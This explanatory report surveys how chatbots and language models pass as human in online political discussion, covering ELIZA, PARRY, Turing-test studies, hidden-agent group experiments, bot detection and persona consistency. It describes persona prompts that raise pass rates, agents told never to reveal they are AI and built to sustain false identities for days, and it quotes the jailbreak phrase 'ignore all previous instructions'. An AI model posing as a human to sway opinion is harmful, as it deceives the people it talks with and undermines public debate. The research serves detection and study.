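# How well language models pass as human, persuade and avoid detection in online political conversation

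## From scripted replies to language models

Since the 1960s, programmers have written software that can hold a typed conversation, and by the early 1990s someone had used such software in a political dispute. The early programs were rule-based chatbots, which match what a person types against patterns that a programmer wrote in advance, then fill in a prepared reply. A language model instead learns from large amounts of text and writes its reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on the whole conversation so far. It can argue about rents or immigration with a stranger who does not know that a machine is answering. That makes it useful to anyone running an influence operation, which is an organised attempt to sway opinion through accounts that hide who runs them.

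Studies of these models measure how often people mistake them for humans, how much they change opinions, and how reliably people, software and platforms can detect them. The older scripted programs are the natural baseline for all three. They deserve to be taken seriously because some of them fooled people with very simple methods.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA in the 1960s as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he did not set out to invent a chatbot, a word that dates only from the 1990s. ELIZA read its conversational rules from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who rephrases a patient's statements as questions.

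*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow by hand. Given the input "You are very helpful", the program scans the sentence from left to right, looking up each word in its list of keywords and swapping the pronouns, so that "you" becomes "I". The result, "I are very helpful", is ungrammatical, but the user never sees it. "You" is the only keyword, so the program tries the patterns filed under that word in order. The first pattern needs the words "I remind you of" and fails. The second needs "I are", with anything before or after, and matches.

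The program splits the matched sentence into pieces, the last of which is "very helpful". Each pattern has a list of reply templates. The first template here is "What makes you think I am" followed by the last piece, which produces "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the same pattern matches, the program uses the second template, "Does it please you to believe I am". Weizenbaum's printed script has four templates for this pattern, so the first one returns only at the fifth match.

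ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the keyword "everybody" ranks above "I" because people who say it usually have someone particular in mind, and the program can reply with a question about who that is. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on".

When "my" is the top keyword in a sentence, ELIZA stores a reworked copy that it may use later, when an input matches none of its rules. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says early on that "my boyfriend made me come here." Many lines later she types only "Bullies." ELIZA, which has kept nothing else she typed, asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The program produced this seemingly insightful reply from a stored string because "bullies" matched no rule.

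The same rules fail on a sentence like "It's clear to me if not to you." The word "if" has priority over the pronouns. Swapping the pronouns gives "It's clear to you if not to I", the pattern for "if" keeps the words after it, and a template adds a stock phrase in front to make the reply "Do you think its likely that not to I?" A version of DOCTOR printed that reply in September 1972, in a session that Cerf (1973) published as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*. Shrager (2026), in *PARRY Parries Again*, points out that this DOCTOR was a later rewrite in another programming language, but the rules in Weizenbaum's own script produce the same reply.

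Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because a therapist can seem ignorant without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the doctor has a reason for asking. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), who got the original code running again in December 2024 from a printout in Weizenbaum's papers, quote him making the same point about the San Francisco fishing fleet in *ELIZA Reanimated*. The user therefore supplies most of the intelligence in the conversation. Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and the program still fools some people. When Jones and Bergen (2025) used a version of ELIZA as a deliberately weak opponent in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, judges picked it over a real person as the human in 23% of games.

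### PARRY

The complaint about things being clear "to me if not to you" came from another program. PARRY, the work of the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford, simulated a paranoid patient. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, gave the patient a biography: 28 years old, single, a post office clerk who had attacked a bookmaker over an unpaid bet and now feared the man's friends in the underworld. They also gave him three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale that runs up to 20. A threat raises fear, an insult raises anger, and either one raises mistrust. For fear and anger, each rise is a fraction *r* of the distance left to the top:

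new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level)

An insult with *r* = 0.5 raises anger from 0 to 10, but adds only 5 if anger is already at 10. After each exchange, anger normally falls by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05, so a single rude remark leaves the patient wary for the rest of the session. PARRY counterattacks when anger dominates and becomes evasive when fear and mistrust do.

Unlike ELIZA, PARRY had a mood that carried over from one exchange to the next, but it was hardly better at handling language. It worked from keywords, most of its replies were prewritten, and when it recognised nothing it tended to return to its simulated obsession. "I went to the races" appears six times in its session with DOCTOR. Colby and colleagues acknowledged that this suited them well, since rigidity is typical of paranoia and a program stuck on one subject resembles a paranoid patient. Colby's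 group later asked psychiatrists to tell PARRY's transcripts from those of real patients. The psychiatrists were right 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

That figure is impressive for a keyword program, but it reflects the role as much as the software. A therapist can plausibly answer a question with another question, a paranoid patient can plausibly ignore it, and an angry partisan can plausibly do either.

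### Scripted accounts in political argument

Usenet was a worldwide system of text discussion groups, older than the web. In 1993 and 1994, its groups on history and the Middle East filled with posts signed "Serdar Argic". The account denied the Armenian genocide, the Ottoman Empire's mass killing of Armenians from 1915 on, and claimed that Armenians had massacred Turks instead. It averaged more than 100 posts a day and made tens of thousands in total.

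Armeniapedia's *Serdar Argic* reprints a retrospective that describes the formula. A post that mentioned Turkey or Armenia drew a reply that inserted the poster's name into stock abuse about "criminal Armenian grandparents", even if the poster was, say, Japanese, followed by a long prepared essay. The program apparently could not distinguish Turkey the country from turkey the bird. Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* (1996) describes a wave of hostile replies every Thanksgiving, when Americans wrote about their dinner.

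People who argued back got more harangues and wilder accusations. The number of posts was enough to do damage, even if nobody found them convincing. Ordinary conversation in soc.history, the main history group, almost stopped, and its regulars founded a new group in which a moderator approved every post.

The accounts agree that the program responded to keywords with canned tirades, but other details remain unclear. Observers inferred that a program was posting from the repetitive output, though a few posts answered specific statements, so a person probably stepped in at times. Internet Underground dates the activity to around 1988, while other accounts put it in the early 1990s. They also disagree on whether the network provider cut the site off in April 1994 or the operator stopped. The claim that a foreign secret service funded the activity rests on anonymous sources.

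Hostility also helped programs pass as human in private chat. In 1989 Mark Humphrys, a student in Dublin, left an ELIZA-style program answering messages while he was out, and a student in Iowa told it about his love life, apparently without realising it was a program. In *How my program passed the Turing Test*, Humphrys (2008) attributes its success to profanity, relentless aggression and prurient questions. In the 1990s, people wrote bots for IRC, a live chat system, that posted ready-made diatribes whenever a certain word came up (*Talking With Bots*, How We Get To Next).

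The social media bots of the 2010s changed the scale more than the technique. Most did not converse. One operator would control hundreds or thousands of accounts, very often on Twitter, that reposted and liked chosen messages and pushed the same hashtags, so that a slogan looked more popular than it was. Operations that needed someone to argue paid people to do it. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, for instance, employed staff to write posts and comments under invented American identities. Paying people to converse was expensive, which limited how many strangers an operation could engage one by one. The bots' fixed text also helped defenders, because software can easily find a thousand accounts that post the same sentence within the same hour.

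### How a language model produces a reply

Around 1985, a Usenet bot that worked on a different principle posted to a singles group as "Mark V. Shaney", a pun on "Markov chain". A Markov chain picks each word based only on the previous word or few words, using counts of which words followed which in a body of text, in this case other people's posts. The output was new, and according to Internet Underground it almost made sense. Some readers thought for a while that Mark was a person. But the method did nothing to connect the end of a sentence to its beginning, or to what someone else had said.

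A language model also picks its next piece of text by probability, but it takes far more into account. The software around the model gives it one long text containing the instructions and the conversation so far, including the latest message. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

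Suppose someone complained about bus fares ten messages ago, and the model's reply so far reads "You said yourself that the". "Bus fares" is now a likely continuation because the complaint is part of the text the model is working from, even though no programmer wrote a rule about buses. The software usually picks each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so running the same conversation twice gives two differently worded replies.

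The model stores nothing from one message to the next, so the software feeds it the transcript again each time. Any text that no longer fits into the input is lost unless the software has saved it somewhere.

After its first round of training, a language model is poor at conversation because it simply continues text. Given a question, it may add a second question instead of an answer. Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Developers typically train it on examples of good replies, then have it write many replies of its own and reinforce those that human raters or automatic graders prefer. The resulting model answers what people ask, declines some requests, and normally presents itself as an AI assistant. It also tends to write in a helpful, tidy, slightly long-winded style that many readers have learned to recognise, which makes it harder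 for the model to pass as a human stranger on a forum.

Instructions can override much of it. A persona prompt is a set of written instructions that tells a model what kind of person to present itself as. Jones and Bergen compared two prompts, one of which told the model little more than that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The other also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had settled on this character after trying five prompts and seven models. Without any retraining, the models given the character passed as human much more often than the same models without it. Colby's group had to write a whole program to simulate one post office clerk, whereas a persona prompt takes about a page of plain English and can be rewritten to produce a different character, such as a retired teacher.

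A chat model only answers when someone writes to it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and accounts so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. The model writes a command in an agreed format, for example to search the web or save a note. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then decides on the next step. In an influence operation, an agent can also find a conversation, read up on it and come back to it the next day, which used to take a person or a rigid script.

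### What each kind of system can do

The difference is easiest to see in four things that a political argument demands of anyone who takes part in it.

| Task | Rule-based chatbot | Typical 2010s bot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an unexpected question | Deflects it. ELIZA's script meets most questions containing "what" with lines like "Why do you ask" | Gives no answer | Writes an answer to the point, which may be false |
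| Remember what it said | Barely. ELIZA stores a few of the user's phrases and none of its own; PARRY keeps a mood | Keeps no record of a conversation | Has the transcript to work from, as far as it fits; an agent can also reread saved notes |
| Rebut a new objection | Only if the programmer foresaw it. "Serdar Argic" mostly sent another tirade | Posts the same message again | Takes up the content of the objection |
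| Word the same point differently | Rotates through a fixed list of templates | Copies the text, perhaps with small substitutions | Writes a new version each time, though habits of style recur |

The last column describes what the models can do but do not always do. A model can contradict something it wrote an hour earlier, even with the sentence still in its input, and may cite a statistic that does not exist in a confident rebuttal. Still, a suspicious reader could usually expose a scripted account by asking something odd, referring back to an earlier remark, or searching for the same sentence elsewhere, and each of these checks is much less effective against a language model.

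### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

A fluent rebuttal may not change anyone's mind. To test whether it does, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. One group talks with a model that argues for a position. The other, the control group, has a conversation about something unrelated, or none at all. Everyone then rates their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. The control group accounts for other reasons opinions change, such as the day's news or having to think about the question.

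In an invented example, two groups of five people are asked whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The control group answers 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, an average of 50. The group that talked with the model answers 24, 44, 54, 64 and 84, an average of 54, so the persuasive effect is 4 points.

Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers varied to begin with, which the standard deviation measures. The control group's answers lie 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30 points from their average. The squares of those distances average 400, and the square root of that is 20, so the standard deviation is 20 points. Dividing 4 by 20 gives an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

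This second figure allows comparison between studies that used different scales, but it can be misleading because it also depends on how much people's opinions vary. On a question where most people hold similar views, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 4-point shift would count as 0.4. On one where people are sharply divided, with a standard deviation of 40, it would count as 0.1. Both figures are therefore worth knowing.

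An average also doesn't show who shifted. A gap of 4 points can mean that everyone shifted a little, or that one person in five shifted by 20 points and the rest didn't shift at all, which are quite different outcomes for an election.

Five people per group would be too few to show an effect, because with a spread of 20 points, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 12 points between the groups about a third of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error shrinks to a little under 2 points either way, so an effect of 4 points is clear. Many experiments narrow the margin further by asking for the same rating before the conversation and adjusting for it. A rating given minutes after the chat may still overstate the lasting effect, so some researchers ask the same people again weeks later.

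## Whether people can tell they are talking to a machine

Before an account with a false identity can persuade anyone, the other person has to believe it is run by a human. The standard test of that belief is a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one a person and the other a machine, and then says which is which. Turing intended the game as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. It also measures how often a stranger who sees only text mistakes the machine for the person, which is narrower but more useful for studying online politics.

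### The three-party Turing test

Some researchers use a simpler, two-party version of the Turing test, in which a judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that after five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for a human 54% of the time, and ELIZA 22% of the time. The online game Human or Not? used the same format and drew more than 1.5 million players in its first month, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). After two minutes of chat, players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot.

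A figure like 54% is hard to interpret because a trusting judge will call almost any partner human and a suspicious one almost none. In Turing's version, exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so a judge's general trust or suspicion makes no difference. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person, which should make the game harder for the machine. Judges in earlier three-party tests spotted older language models more than 90% of the time.

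Jones and Bergen (2026) used this stricter design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and wrote first in both. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed alone would not reveal which witness was the machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

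This produced 1,023 usable games. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages, long enough for a greeting and a few questions but hardly for an argument. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. A win rate of 50% means interrogators could not tell the machine from the human.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
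|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt | 69.2% | 75.5% | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona prompt | 45.4% | 64.7% | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

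GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are OpenAI models, and LLaMa comes from Meta. The persona was the young, introverted slang user already described.

A machine could win 50% of its games by imitating a human perfectly, or because the judges clicked at random to collect their fee. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to separate these two cases. If the judges had clicked at random, ELIZA would also have won about half of its games. It won 31 of 133, so most judges were reading the messages and could recognise a bad imitation. This doesn't show that the same judges would have noticed a much subtler flaw.

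The case for GPT-4.5 depends less on this check. If judges had clicked at random, it would have won about 127 of its 254 games, and rarely more than 143. It won 185, so the judges must have seen a difference between the two witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, rather than guessed.

A machine can do better than people at seeming human because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a real person may fit that idea badly. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or seemed too rude to be an AI, so part of its 23% comes from what they expected of modern AI and owes little to the program's skill. The model had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they had been given the same instructions.

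### Questions and reasons that went with correct verdicts

Interrogators mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined people would ask.

Popular questions, such as those about the weather or human experiences, were associated with some of the least accurate verdicts, probably because the models' training data contains so much writing about things like falling in love. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, typed nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that aims to make a model abandon its role. The few people who tried these tricks may have been better judges to begin with, so the tricks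 themselves may not explain the accuracy.

The reasons people gave for their verdicts show a similar mismatch. They most often cited a witness's writing style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%), but the most accurate verdicts were based on how directly a witness handled questions and on what the witness did not know. One interrogator noticed that a witness always answered with another question. Others judged a witness human because the witness had made an error or had not known something that any AI should know. To pass, a language model, unlike ELIZA, has to appear unable to answer many questions that it could easily answer.

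### Longer games, different judges and the role of the prompt

Interrogators were more accurate in the longer games against LLaMa, which suggested that five minutes might be too short. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study with 205 Prolific participants, who had to keep talking for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave GPT-5 the same persona. A typical conversation now had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%).

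People still could not pick out the human when games lasted 15 minutes instead of five, though the extra time may have helped them a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games and ELIZA 27%, and both did worse over 15 minutes. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the OpenAI results can't show whether the extra time helped because the two studies used different models.

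A newer experiment had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in Finland in May 2026. They expected it to fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. Each participant questioned a person and the model while answering someone else's questions. Of the 36 who finished, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

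Participants learned less about each other than the games' length of 30 to 100 minutes suggests. The average participant asked only about five questions and spent part of the time answering. The sample is also small. If people could identify the human 60% of the time, 33 definite verdicts would still give a result this bad or worse about one time in five. The model was also told to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. The result is evidence against the idea that models pass only in English, but it doesn't rule out a modest ability to detect them.

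Another objection is that the judges had no practice. Jones and Bergen's interrogators played four games each and received no feedback between games. However, frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on their accuracy, and neither did knowledge of language models or age.

Each machine fooled students less often than Prolific workers, with a gap of 19 points for LLaMa. Shared knowledge may have helped the students, who could ask a supposed fellow student about campus slang or places to have lunch. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real fellow student in 69% of games.

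Expertise in a subject can also help people recognize a machine. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. On a political forum for nurses or farmers, people in the trade might notice similar gaps.

In a small experiment reported in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), even people who knew someone often failed to tell them from a machine. A system that drew on ten years of one author's private messages imitated that author for 20 friends and colleagues, with the real author in the same chat. Thirteen of the 20 identified the author correctly, which could be luck with so few people. The chat was a game with a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to stop friends from simply asking about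 shared memories, as they could in ordinary life.

None of these people had been trained to spot machines, so Jones and Bergen's results apply to untrained people, as most people in comment sections are. For future studies, Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying for correct answers, and letting people practise with feedback.

Lack of practice may matter mainly because people's ideas about AI go out of date. In the Finnish experiment, 16 participants took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 judgments, of which 2 were correct, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. In most of these cases, the model had written the more colloquial Finnish. One participant chose an answer because it lacked a comma and used a colloquial verb form, ignoring what it said. Participants who probed what they believed were language models' weaknesses tended to do better, but this happened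 in only 24 of 178 rounds of questioning.

The prompt made more difference than anything else Jones and Bergen varied. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36% and was not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group of participants. This weakens the result as evidence of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out how to do so.

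The objection has little force for political deception, because whoever runs the account also writes the prompt. It may be weakening in general too. Segersven and Henttonen told ChatGPT 5.2 about their experiment, asked it to suggest a prompt, and used its answer, adding only an instruction about length. The suggested prompt described an ordinary young Finn who is comfortable online, similar to the character in Jones and Bergen's prompt.

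### When nobody has mentioned machines

Judges in a Turing test know that one witness is a machine and spend the whole conversation trying to identify it, whereas people in an online discussion are usually thinking about something else. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this second situation by placing language-model agents in groups without telling the other members (*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*).

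The experiment involved 786 people in 471 groups. Each group had three members, of whom none, one or two were AI agents. The groups had ten minutes of text chat to rank items for survival in winter, discuss a moral dilemma about a self-driving car, or invent a film plot. The researchers instructed the agents to write casually and never to reveal that they were artificial. Some agents were supportive and looked for agreement, while others were contrarian and raised objections. Afterwards the participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

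| Teammate | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Person | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

Participants correctly labelled 217 of 685 agents as AI, a hit rate of 31.7%. They also labelled 245 of 887 real people as AI, a false alarm rate of 27.6%, so they were only slightly more likely to call an agent a machine than to call a person one. The hit rate has to be compared with the false alarm rate because someone who called every teammate a machine would have a hit rate of 100%.

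Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", puts the two rates into a single number. The idea is that every teammate leaves an impression of being more or less machine-like. Impressions of agents vary, as do impressions of people, and the calculation treats each set as a bell curve with the same spread. A participant says "AI" when the impression passes a certain threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

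d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The z of 50% is 0, and shares below 50% have a negative z. For the hit rate of 31.7% it is −0.476, which means that the threshold lay 0.476 standard deviations above the centre of the agents' curve. For the false alarm rate of 27.6% it is −0.595. So:

d′ = −0.476 − (−0.595) = 0.119, or about 0.12

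Participants caught 32% of the agents. With the same false alarm rate, they would have caught 66% if their d′ had been 1 and 92% if it had been 2. A d′ of 0 would mean they could not tell agents from people at all.

The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from just below 0 to 0.26, so participants' true ability to tell agents from people was between none and slight. The "not sure" answers count towards the totals in both rates, but leaving them out still gives a d′ of about 0.12. Participants rated agents a little lower than people for humanness, at 5.1 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale, which suggests that they sensed some difference but could not act on it.

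Supportive and contrarian agents were equally hard to spot. In groups of two people and one agent, d′ was −0.07 for supportive agents and 0.02 for contrarian ones, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. Participants did notice the difference in manner, rating supportive agents 5.6 out of 7 for trust and contrarian ones 4.9, but they did not treat agreement or disagreement as a sign of whether a speaker was human. This is the experiment's most relevant result for political forums, where an agent would often be there to argue.

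Yan, Jin and colleagues also looked for individuals who were good at detection and found no sign of them. Knowledge of AI did not help. However, the evidence on individuals is weak because each participant made only two judgments, too few to distinguish skill from luck.

The conversations contained enough clues for a statistical model to identify most of the agents. The researchers trained the model on each teammate's word choice, range of vocabulary and response times, and tested it only on groups it had not been trained on. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.983. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model also picked out the agent in 95.3% of 149 mixed groups, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did just as well without the response times.

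The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. Participants relied on other cues and misread some of them. They were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although across all the groups slow replies were the better sign of an agent. They also took conversational wording as a sign of a person, although the agents scored higher for it.

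The software had an advantage over the participants because it had learned from labelled examples of the same kinds of agents following the same kinds of instructions, while the participants had one ten-minute chat and no feedback. Differently designed agents would leave different traces. Still, the result shows that the participants failed even though there were clues in the chats.

Di Maio and colleagues also mixed people and models in groups, but explained the game to everyone. The 17 people and 19 language models talked in rooms of four for three minutes, then tried to identify the humans. People sometimes mistook the models for humans in this experiment too, though it was small.

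### Reading a discussion from outside

Many people read political arguments online without joining in, so they never get to ask a question. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) studied such readers. They took real discussions from Reddit, a forum site, and had a language model replace every comment with one of about the same length. They kept the usernames, profile pictures and order of replies. Participants saw the real and artificial versions side by side and had to choose the real one.

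The 203 participants made 1,205 choices and got 61% right. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3 70B, a smaller Meta model. The models had no individual personas, only an instruction to behave like Reddit users. Participants mistook the models' threads for real ones 39% of the time, which is close to the 36% and 38% that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa achieved without a persona in the three-party game. The tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much, but no model without a persona reached 50% in either.

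Bouleimen and colleagues present 39% as above the 30% threshold they give for passing the Turing test. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the 30% comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000 and was not his criterion for passing the test. Readers guessing at random would be wrong 50% of the time, so these readers had some ability to tell, though not much with Llama 3.

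Longer threads did not reliably improve accuracy. Participants did best with eight comments and fell back towards chance with sixteen, possibly because they stopped reading carefully. Afterwards, the researchers looked at how the 58 most accurate participants explained their choices. Most mentioned style, especially writing that was too formal or polished for Reddit, with too few typos and too little slang. Others noticed that the artificial users agreed with each other too much or explained too much.

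The threads covered subjects such as food, sport, health and relationships. Polite agreement would probably stand out more in an argument about immigration, so these models might have been easier to detect there. But the contrarian agents in the group experiment show that a prompt can remove that clue.

All of these experiments used text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, human judges were right 73% of the time. Machines are apparently still easier to recognize in speech than in text, but political discussion in forums and comment sections is written.

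### Taking people for machines

Whenever a machine wins a three-party game, the interrogator has also mistaken a real person for a machine, which is a false positive. GPT-4.5's 185 wins therefore produced 185 false positives. They also occurred in the experiment by Yan, Jin and colleagues, where participants could label both teammates human but still labelled 28% of real people AI after working with them for ten minutes.

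On a real forum, false accusations could easily outnumber correct ones, because most accounts probably belong to people. Suppose machines run 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts, and its members judge accounts as well as the participants in that experiment did. They would correctly accuse about 16 machines but also accuse about 262 of the 950 people, so 94% of their accusations would be false.

People's politics affect which accounts they take for bots. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020), Yan, Yang and colleagues at Indiana University showed 656 people Twitter profiles with political identities and asked them to distinguish bots from humans. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to take conservative humans for bots, and Republicans were more likely to take conservative bots for humans. Both groups erred in the direction that suited their side, but not symmetrically.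 Conservative profiles caused more confusion in general, and Republicans did worse at the task overall. *Not our kind of crowd!*, which draws partly on a survey of 452 Twitter users, also reports that partisanship distorts both people's idea of bots and their ability to identify them.

The Indiana team followed this up with two experiments on how people think about bots, reported in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Participants estimated what share of social media accounts were bots, classified 20 profiles without being told how they had done, and then estimated the share again. The average estimate rose from 31.9% to 37.8%. The true share is uncertain, partly because researchers don't agree on what counts as a bot. But Twitter estimated that 5% of its accounts were false or spam in 2021, and academic researchers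 estimated that 9% to 15% were automated in 2017.

Participants' confidence in their ability to recognise bots fell from 4.8 on a seven-point scale before the task to 4.2 afterwards. Their initial confidence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, and those who became more confident during the task did slightly worse than the rest. Support for the strictest regulation of bots rose from 27% to 39%. A few minutes of looking for bots may have made people more suspicious without making them better at identifying bots, but there was no control group, so some of these changes may come from answering the same questions twice.

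Both Indiana studies used social media profiles rather than conversations with language models, and they don't show that people are generally too suspicious. In *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is*, participants were more likely to misclassify bots than real accounts. The group experiment had a similar result, with participants labelling 52% of the agents as human and 28% of the people as AI.

Falsely calling an account a bot can also be a convenient way to avoid answering what it says. The Indiana researchers note that people can use the label to reject an account with opposing political views. In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Texty described the same temptation on a larger scale in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). An unconfirmed story had spread that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russia's bots. Renée DiResta, a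 former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the outlet that the story appealed to people partly because it is comforting to believe that one's political opponents are not real.

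## Keeping up a false identity over days and weeks

The conversations in the Turing tests described above all lasted under two hours, and most took about five minutes. To become a familiar voice in a local forum or a friend in someone's private messages, an operator's account has to seem human for much longer.

In *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper about AI copies of people, Brunet (2026) distinguishes two reasons a false identity is harder to keep up over a longer conversation or a longer period. A model has more chances to contradict itself as it sends more messages, and as days pass it becomes apparent that nothing happens to it between conversations, whereas a real person catches a cold or changes jobs. Ten exchanges over six months therefore test something different from ten thousand in a week. Brunet conjectures that a convincing manner is enough to fool strangers briefly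 and that memory matters more as people get to know each other, but almost all the existing evidence comes from short tests.

### What an agent adds to the model

People would quickly spot an ordinary chat model in a friendship by text message. Its style is tidy, it can't write first, it replies at once, and its replies don't reflect that a night has passed since the last message. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had to solve these problems in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, when they built an agent that posed as a new acquaintance on WhatsApp for a week.

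The agent had a written biography, so its answers about work or family drew on the same facts each day. To help the model remember earlier days, the software gave it summaries of them along with the most recent messages. A separate component decided whether to restart the conversation after a long silence. Another adjusted the style and timing of replies to resemble those of a person texting between other tasks. Rule-based chatbots had very little of this; PARRY, for example, did not message people the next day to resume a conversation.

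### Contradictions

Older programs had an advantage in keeping a life story consistent. PARRY's replies were mostly prewritten, so its story could hardly change, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) looked for such contradictions with an automated interrogation. The questioner asked 10 basic questions about age, work and family, then 40 follow-ups that built on earlier answers, then the basic questions again. A second model checked each answer against everything the persona had already claimed. One persona, a retired school librarian, later said she worked at an elementary school. Another named its spouse, said that this person had died in 2004, and dated the marriage certificate to 2018, answers that conflict only when taken together. One agent gave its year of birth as 1999 and later as 1944.

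Sixty-three real people went through the same interrogation and contradicted themselves in 6% of their answers. Four of the five groups of personas that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash contradicted themselves in 2% to 3% of answers. Personas on the commercial service Character.ai did so in 25%.

An agent can avoid contradicting itself by not answering questions, which makes the low rates less impressive. People gave a substantive answer to 86% of questions, while those four groups did so for only 38% to 71%. Some personas also made claims that a web search could disprove. One gave a website address for a heritage tour company, but the site did not exist.

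When Kim and colleagues asked the basic questions again in a new session, without the earlier conversation, the five Gemini groups' answers matched their earlier ones 79% to 92% of the time. An agent without saved notes might therefore contradict itself from one day to the next, for example about how many children it has.

### Drift

A persona can also fade without any two statements conflicting. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had another model judge consistency in three ways. It checked whether each line fit the written persona, whether each line fit the earlier ones, and whether the conversation so far still implied the right answers to a fixed set of questions about the character. Each score is the share of checks that the model playing the character passes.

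In casual conversation, a small Llama model scored 99% for agreement with its own earlier lines but only 62% for agreement with its persona. In the same work, simulated patients with depression became cheerful after a few turns. Further training that rewarded consistency cut inconsistency by more than 55%. *SPASM* (2026) describes a related method. Before each turn, it asks the same questions in a separate copy of the conversation, so that they don't affect the chat, and measures how far the answers have moved from the first set.

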